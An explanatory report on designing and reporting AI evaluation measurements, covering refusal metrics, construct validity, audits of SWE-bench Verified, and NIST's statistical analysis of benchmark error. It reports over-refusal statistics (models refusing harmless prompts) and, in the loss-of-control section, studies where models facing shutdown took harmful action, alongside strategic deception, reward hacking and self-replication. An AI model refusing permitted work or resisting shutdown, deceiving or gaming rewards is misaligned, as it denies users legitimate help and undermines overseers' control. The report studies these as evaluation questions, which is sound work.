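# Designing and reporting measurements for AI evaluation and assurance

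## What a measurement is and what a report can claim

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. The result is usually a number, such as the share of programming problems solved or harmful requests refused. Developers evaluate their models before release, and governments, customers and outside researchers also run their own tests. In an assurance report, an assessor states what they examined, what criteria they used, and how confident they are in their conclusion. Accountants have long written such reports on company finances, but the practice is new for AI and its criteria are still being developed.

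Most of the qualities people want to know about in an AI system, such as safety or programming skill, are abstract and can't be measured directly, as length can with a ruler. Measurement theory, which developed largely in psychology and education, calls such a quality a construct and treats a score as indirect evidence about it. Several steps lie between the construct and a published claim such as "the model refuses dangerous requests", and the evaluator's choice at each step can change the score.

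### From construct to claim

Read literally, the statement is true of a model that refuses everything. People who make it presumably mean that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which are two separate quantities. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 models with downloadable weights. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and answered 11.7% of the harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B was under 1% on both.

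Evaluators also need to define "dangerous". Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 prompts from two standard collections of harmful requests. By a keyword count, 112 of the prompts concerned copyrighted material, and the models complied with these more often than with any other category (45.9%). An evaluator who considers copying a passage from a novel perhaps unlawful but hardly dangerous would drop those prompts, which would raise the refusal rate.

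The next step is operationalisation, which means choosing the tasks, conditions and scoring rules that turn a construct into observations. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 requests for help with protein design, in groups of three. The requests in each group share a task but differ in target, which is an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled agent. The team sent every request to 19 models, five times each, under one fixed system prompt (standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's message). They then tried four other wordings of the system prompt on a subset of 36 requests and five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others, although the ranking of providers stayed the same.

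The estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate, including the population of tasks and the conditions. Larsen collected 20 replies to each prompt, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). For Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1% of all replies were refusals. But only 68% of the prompts drew the same kind of reply all 20 times, so the share of prompts that the model *always* refused is at most 68%. "The model refuses" could reasonably refer to either quantity, but the share of replies is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the share of prompts always refused is more relevant to an attacker who keeps asking.

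Even "the model" is ambiguous. Weidener and colleagues found the same reason code on 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, and inferred that the refusals come more from the route by which customers reach the model than from its weights. If so, the estimand is a property of a commercial service, and the same weights could give a different number behind a different interface.

A metric is the rule that turns observations into a number. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses a simple one alongside a model-based check:

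refusal rate = (responses that contain a refusal keyword) ÷ (queries in the benchmark)

This rule counts a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then helps anyway, but not if it is evasive and contains none of the listed phrases. Many evaluators therefore have a second language model label each reply. Larsen's labels were refuse, partial and comply. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and gave partial answers another 14.4%, so an evaluator who counts partial answers as refusals would report 92.9%. The refusal rate also depends on the judge model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 83.1% with one judge and 79.3% with another.

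The choice of metric can also change how models rank. In *RefusalBench*, strict refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models, and Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by that rate. It ranked first, with 0.787, on Youden's J, which is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of mistaken ones.

To get a result, the evaluator decides how many times to run the procedure. Many safety tests send each prompt once. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen tested small models, and large ones may be more consistent.

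Measurement uncertainty is the range of values compatible with the result. Its width depends on what the evaluator treats as the sample. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as elsewhere. They gave two 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges computed so that 95 in 100 such studies would capture the true value. The interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they grouped the data by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when they grouped it by model. The wider interval is the better guide for generalising to models outside the study, because only four of the 19 models tested came from Anthropic.

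The last step is the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the burden of proof grows with the distance between what the evaluator measured and what they assert. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, that is fair evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Larsen used plainly worded requests without the trick phrasings attackers use, so "Llama 3.1 8B is safe" goes far beyond the data. A qualified claim, which names its scope, conditions, uncertainty and limits, would have to mention how the requests were worded.

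### Scales and their arithmetic

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of scale for AI measurements. The scales differ in which arithmetic operations are meaningful.

| Scale | Example | Permissible arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (names only) | Type of harm: copyright, hacking | Counting; finding the most common category |
| Ordinal (ordered categories) | Refuse, partial, comply | The above, plus ranks and medians |
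| Interval (equal steps, arbitrary zero) | Temperature in Celsius | The above, plus differences and averages |
| Ratio (equal steps, true zero) | Number or share of replies refused | The above, plus "twice as much" |

Mistakes are especially common with ordered categories, because they are so easy to number and average. Suppose model A gives five refusals and five full answers, and model B gives ten partial answers. If refuse, partial and comply are scored 0, 1 and 2, both models average 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 3, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1, so A looks worse. With 0, 2 and 3, A averages 1.5 and B averages 2, so B looks worse. All three codings preserve the order of the categories, so the ranking depends on which coding is chosen. The counts of full answers, five for A and none for B, don't depend on the coding. Averaging ordered categories is common, as with school grades, and often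 harmless, but an evaluator who does it should check that the conclusion holds under another coding.

A refusal rate has a true zero, so a model that refuses 80% of requests refuses twice as often as one that refuses 40%. That doesn't make it twice as safe, because the ratio scale applies to the count of refusals, and safety, the construct behind that count, may not have one.

### Reliability and validity

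Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from the case of measuring someone's height several times. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value, h. But people tend to add a little to their height on dating profiles, so averaging more of those heights makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

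A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or another grader makes it. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York City schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

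Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care with models that predict future medical costs, assuming that the costliest patients have the greatest need. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs at the same level of need. Jacobs and Wallach report findings by Obermeyer and colleagues on one such model. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. The model could therefore have selected the wrong patients even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

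External validity is how far a result holds outside the test's conditions. For example, *AfriGuard* (2026) tested language models on unsafe prompts in African languages and on English translations of the same prompts. The models refused more often in English, though Amharic and Swahili were partial exceptions, with higher refusal rates in some cases. A refusal rate from an English test would therefore overstate the protection that many speakers of these languages get.

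### Where the ideas come from

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed how to validate a test when there is no adequate criterion to compare it with, as with proneness to anxiety. The investigator then needs several kinds of evidence. For example, scores should go along with other signs of anxiety and should not simply follow social class. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had called any claim beyond a test's specific criterion "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl replied that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, merged the various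 kinds of validity into one, which also covers the consequences of using a test. In 1995 Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores rather than of the test itself, and named two persistent threats to it: a test can leave out part of the construct, or pick up something irrelevant to it. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, made the idea easier to apply by having investigators write out the argument from score to conclusion or decision, then look for evidence on its weakest assumptions.

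Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition into the debate on algorithmic fairness, and Wallach and colleagues extended it to generative AI. They distinguish a loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements, and criticise AI researchers for tending to skip the definition. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, for instance, left paid annotators to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Researchers still dispute parts of the tradition; Salaudeen and colleagues, for example, do not follow Messick in treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Governments have nonetheless adopted the tradition's vocabulary. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, instructs evaluators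 to define the construct before they run anything.

### Five statements that readers confuse

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US civil-liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observes that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that nearly identical techniques can go by different names. The technique is therefore a poor guide to what kind of statement one is reading. It helps more to check who made the statement and what they assessed the system against.

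| Statement | Who makes it | Against what criteria | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result: "79.3% of replies were refusals" | Whoever ran the test, often the developer | The test's own scoring rule | Whether the score reflects the construct; whether 79.3% is good |
| Evaluation finding: "the model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests" | An evaluator inside or outside the company | A stated construct and purpose | Behaviour in other conditions; whether to deploy the model |
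| Auditor's conclusion: "the developer's refusal figures are accurate" | An assessor with some independence | The developer's claims, or criteria from elsewhere | Anything outside the agreed scope; whether the criteria were the right ones |
| Certificate: "the system meets standard X" | A body with authority to certify | The requirements of a named standard | Risks that the standard omits; later versions of the system |
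| Finding of legal compliance: "the company met its duty under this law" | A court or regulator | The law, applied to particular facts | Other laws; later conduct; risks the law does not reach |

The auditor's conclusion probably causes the most trouble, because it can be about either the system or someone's description of the system. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its developer claims from evaluating it against independent criteria. Checking claims lends itself to a yes or no, but a developer who claims little can pass easily. The accounting firm PwC suggested to NTIA that management assert that it complies with a standard or framework, and that a third party then give assurance on that assertion. A reader of the report needs to know the criteria, how much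 assurance the auditor offers, who was responsible for what, and the limitations. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US auditors, told NTIA that an accountant's report supplies all of these.

A test result can be evidence for a legal finding, but it is not itself a legal finding. Bogen describes proposals that would require companies to measure disparities in their systems' outcomes, and someone could later challenge those disparities under civil rights law. The measurement shows how large a disparity is, but whether it is unlawful depends on the law and norms of the field, such as housing or employment, as NTIA notes of discrimination generally.

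## Whether a test measures what its name says: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems released in August 2024. AI developers have widely used it to show how well their models do software engineering. Several groups have since compared its scores with other evidence, including the opinions of programmers who run the projects the problems come from. Their results show how far a score can differ from the skill people take it to measure.

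### How the benchmark works

Each problem begins with a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before a programmer dealt with it, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the bug or adds the feature. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken something else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test, and the model's score is the share of the 500 problems it solves.

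SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that contained many unfair problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI treated the resulting benchmark as a measure of autonomous software engineering, which it also tracks under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The estimand is much narrower. It is the share of the 500 problems for which the model's patch passes the tests that came with the original fix.

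### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

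In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One report is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer chose that name and it isn't in the report, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that weren't in the report. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original fix repaired three, and the tests check for all of them. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

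OpenAI audited only problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The research group Epoch AI estimates a lower share, 5% to 10%. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

But some models did solve problems of this kind, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report does not specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. This suggested contamination, which means a model has trained on a test's questions or answers.

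OpenAI then looked for contamination across the benchmark. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the answer and had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. One judge model rated how much they recalled, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes word for word, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID number to do so. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But it published examples rather than a rate, so nobody can use its results to correct a score.

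Both faults are cases of what Messick called picking up something irrelevant to the construct. Strict tests lower the score and remembered answers raise it, so a reader who sees 80.9% can't tell whether it is too high or too low as a measure of how well the model fixes bugs.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Some tests were too lax and could pass incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated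 that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

Even a benchmark with perfect tests and no contamination would leave out part of software engineering. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into the code. They care whether a patch works, but also whether other people can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions.

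METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when graded by the tests.

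Maintainers rejected some patches only because the code was untidy. Other rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, although they had passed every test. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score rose substantially but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, because many more patches passed the tests and then fell short only on code quality.

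METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference falls to 4.1 points a year, and is not statistically significant, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

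METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the hidden tests, but OpenAI's audit found many tests that fail correct patches. METR checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a correct patch. OpenAI may have found more because it chose hard problems. But 27 problems is a small sample, and if the tests reject more correct patches than METR found, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

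Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 problems, at over 40 hours each. The author of a problem lists what a good patch must do and marks some of the criteria as blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. The score for one patch is then:

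- 0, if the patch fails any blocker
- otherwise, the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets

One problem asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning will go to the new place, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

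Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid the faults of earlier benchmarks. A language model adapts the tests to the names a patch uses, so a correct patch should not fail over a name like `get_annotation`. The people who write the criteria check whether deliberately bad patches can pass them and whether good but unusual patches can fail. Cognition keeps the problems private to limit contamination.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0, ranking first on both. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models compared. These were the same models, scored on different problems and against a different standard for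 a good patch.

The score is the share of patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those patches, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. One model could get 45.5% if half its patches cleared the blockers and averaged 91%, and another could get it if 91% cleared them and averaged 50%. A maintainer with little time to fix patches would probably prefer the first model.

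The criteria are also only a stand-in for the maintainers' decision. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so maintainers' judgements vary, but each FrontierCode problem fixes one set of judgements in advance. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria. One could test this with METR's method, by having other maintainers review passing patches blind.

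### The review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark scores are often only weakly linked to the construct they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, selected from the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded the selected articles, recording how each one defined what it measured, how it sampled its problems and used data, whether it ran statistical tests, and whether it discussed validity.

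The news site The Decoder reported that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measure, but that almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed. That leaves about 40% with a clear definition. According to the project's website, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a lead of a point or two may be due to chance.

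Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations and a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Their review covers conference papers, so it contains little about tests that companies publish themselves, such as FrontierCode. SWE-bench Verified would do well on defining what it measures if that were "passes the hidden tests", and much worse if it were "software engineering".

### What validity requires

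Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a benchmark measures a construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach. A nomological network is a set of predicted relations between a construct, other constructs and things one can observe. In psychology, for example, a well-supported theory relates reasoning to narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and to other abilities such as working memory. On this view, a reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to other measures as the network predicts. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the network before they write the benchmark.

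A network for software engineering might predict that models with high scores are also good at finding faults in unfamiliar code, and that maintainers accept more of their patches. It would also predict that scores do not depend on whether a model has seen the problem before. SWE-bench Verified fails this last prediction, and METR's results only partly support the one about maintainers accepting patches. One difficulty is that large models tend to be better than small ones at almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly while measuring different skills. Freiesleben also grants that a network drawn from human psychology may not fit language models, but considers it a sensible starting point because people will read a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

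Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that someone wants to make. They ask whether it concerns a construct or a criterion, which one can observe directly, and what evidence would connect the score to it. A benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. Here is how that works for a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified:

| Claim | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
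| Its patches pass the tests on 80% of these problems | Criterion | The score itself |
| It would do as well on new reports from the same projects | Criterion | Doubtful, because of contamination |
| Maintainers would merge its patches for 80% of the reports | Criterion | METR found much lower rates for models up to late 2025 |
| It can work as an autonomous software engineer | Construct | Needs evidence on vague requests, design choices and response to feedback |

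Freiesleben objects that this kind of approach, which comes from Messick and Kane, gives little help in working out what the construct is. The last row of the table supports this objection, because someone has to decide what counts as software engineering before they can list the missing evidence. But Salaudeen and colleagues also ask about a construct's structure and its relation to other measures, so the two positions overlap a good deal.

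In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended a stricter, causal account, in which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben argues that this is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of a particular place.

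For SWE-bench Verified, though, the causal question is useful even to someone who doubts that "software engineering skill" is a single thing inside a model. An evaluator can check whether GPT-5.2 passed a test because it had memorized the parameter name `edit_only`, either by renaming the parameter or by comparing results on problems from before and after the model's training cutoff. The three accounts find mostly the same faults in SWE-bench Verified but suggest different next steps. Salaudeen and colleagues' account will probably be the most useful to someone who already has a score and must decide what to write about it, and who can narrow the claim immediately. Building a network or tracing causes takes new research.

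### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Validity is harder to establish for safety constructs because scores often can't be compared with anything like a maintainer's decision. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They adapted the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but left out the comparison with an accepted standard, because no such standard exists for these properties.

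Three team members scored each study on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers the whole construct). They rated each as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative evidence. Of the other studies, those with at least two "reasonable" scores made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on their findings, and the rest made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The team then combined the studies for each property and estimated how the result would change with stricter or more lenient scoring. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

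| Property | Studies | Judgement | Range, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that fitted the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
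| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
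| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The same experiment could get different grades for different properties. Lynch and colleagues put models in invented crises where they faced being shut down. The raters graded this as reasonable for measuring agency but only cautionary for measuring self-preservation, because harmful action was the only way for a model to keep its goal, so it might have been solving the problem it was set. Contamination was also a concern in Needham and colleagues' test of whether models can tell when someone is evaluating them. The raters scored its construct validity as insufficient, partly because a model might simply recognise a public benchmark from its training data.

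No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and copy itself would be irresponsible. The studies also cover only models up to mid-2025. "Weakly plausible" therefore describes the tests so far and gives little reassurance about current models.

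The grades need to be reliable. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.24. It was low partly because 79% of all ratings were "proceed with caution". Any two raters gave the same score about 73% of the time, but with ratings this lopsided, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. Gwet's AC1, which allows for this imbalance, was 0.67. The raters seldom disagreed by much, but a scale does little to separate strong studies from weak ones when most ratings are the middle grade. The raters also used AI-generated critiques of the studies and had no strict rule for keeping these separate from the scoring, so their ratings may not have been fully independent.

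## How precise a benchmark score is: NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond

Even when a test measures what it is meant to measure, the score depends partly on chance. A language model may answer the same question differently on another try, and it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of questions. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published an analysis of both sources of chance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in many languages.

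### Two kinds of accuracy

Evaluators usually report the share of questions a model got right without saying what that share estimates. Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities it could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the benchmark's exact questions, averaged over many tries. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the population of similar questions, treating the benchmark as a sample from that population.

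Two models can differ in accuracy on a benchmark's questions but not on similar questions in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If both models give the same answers every time, B is certainly better on these questions, because running the test again would change nothing. But with another 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically move by about five points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that B is better in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the analysis, notes that pairs of models can differ in this way on GPQA-Diamond.

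NIST leaves the choice between the two quantities to the evaluator, who should state it. Wang is stricter, and accepts accuracy on the benchmark's own questions only when those questions are themselves the goal, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public. Few people care about GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for their own sake, so most claims based on it concern generalised accuracy, which still covers only similar questions. Whether such questions measure scientific reasoning is a matter of construct validity, which a margin of error does not address.

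### The two standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each question into two parts:

score = x + ε

Here x is the model's long-run success rate on that question and ε is the luck of one try. If answers are simply right or wrong, the variance of ε is σ² = x(1 − x), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always gives the same result. With n questions and K tries at each, the standard errors are:

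- benchmark accuracy: √[ mean of σ² ÷ (n × K) ]
- generalised accuracy: √[ (variance of x + mean of σ² ÷ K) ÷ n ]

The second formula has an extra term, the variance of x, because some questions are harder than others and another sample might contain more of the hard ones. To see how much this matters, take Miller's illustrative assumption that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the mean of σ² is 1/6. For 198 questions, the 95% margins are:

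| Tries per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±7.0 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.1 points |

The evaluator can bring the first margin close to zero by running more tries, but can bring the second below about four points only by adding questions.

In practice, the evaluator first works out the share of successful tries, p̂, for each question. The standard error of generalised accuracy is the standard deviation of those n shares divided by √n. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs at least two tries per question, and calculates:

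(1 ÷ n) × √[ sum of p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ (K − 1) ]

NIST found that the usual method, which divides the standard deviation across questions by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Treating ten tries at 198 questions as 1,980 independent answers is a worse mistake. In the example above, it gives a margin of ±2.2 points for generalised accuracy, half the correct margin.

Questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers steadier. Lowering it changes the model being tested, and can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right,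 which increases the differences between questions.

These margins limit the differences a benchmark of this size can detect. Miller calculates the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant 80% of the time on a 198-question test, assuming the models' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. The results are 13.2 points with one try per question and 7.5 with ten. Both are a little high, because Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9 when these assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so GPQA-Diamond will often miss a real difference of a few points.

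### Mixed models, step by step

Keller and colleagues recommend a further method, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which statisticians use widely in other fields. It analyses every model's answers to every question together. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Stanford University's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, applies to AI benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Treat each try as a coin toss with its own probability of success, p.
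2. Convert p to log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and 82% becomes about 1.5. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one can add and subtract on this scale without getting a probability above 100%.
3. Set the log-odds equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model of ability 1.5 has an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 0, and a 38% chance on one of difficulty 2.
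4. Assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimate its width from the data. Difficulty is then a "random effect", while each model's ability is a "fixed effect", and the mixture of the two gives the method its name.
5. To get generalised accuracy, average the chance of success over the whole bell curve. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model of ability 1.5 has a generalised accuracy of about 71%. This is below its 82% on a question of average difficulty, because it loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

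On GPQA-Diamond, this approach gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from plain averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also estimated each question's difficulty for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were the hardest, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulties. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

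A GLMM also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, which comes from a model's inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A majority vote over several tries would therefore probably help more on the logic task, where more of the errors occur on some tries but not others.

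The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Question difficulties must roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if chemistry questions form a harder group of their own, though the analyst can add a term for subject. The simple version also assumes that a question is equally hard for any two models of the same ability, and that answers are otherwise independent. Contamination breaks both assumptions, because a question that one model has memorised is easy for that model only. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that a poor fit may reveal a problem with the benchmark.

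*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how much the assumptions can matter. The team compared the factual correctness of the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 paper by paper and got a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A GLMM on the same data gave a p-value below 0.001. The team attributes this to the GLMM's greater statistical power, but their GLMM also assumes that the gap between two reviewers is the same for every paper. If the gap varies, the GLMM's p-value is too small. Averaging by question is usually enough for a single headline accuracy, and a GLMM is most useful to someone who also wants to know about the questions.

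### 83 against 87

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each and gets 83 right. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100), or 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 76% to 90%. This method works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that got all 100 questions right would have a margin of error of zero.

Wilson's interval, a standard alternative from 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

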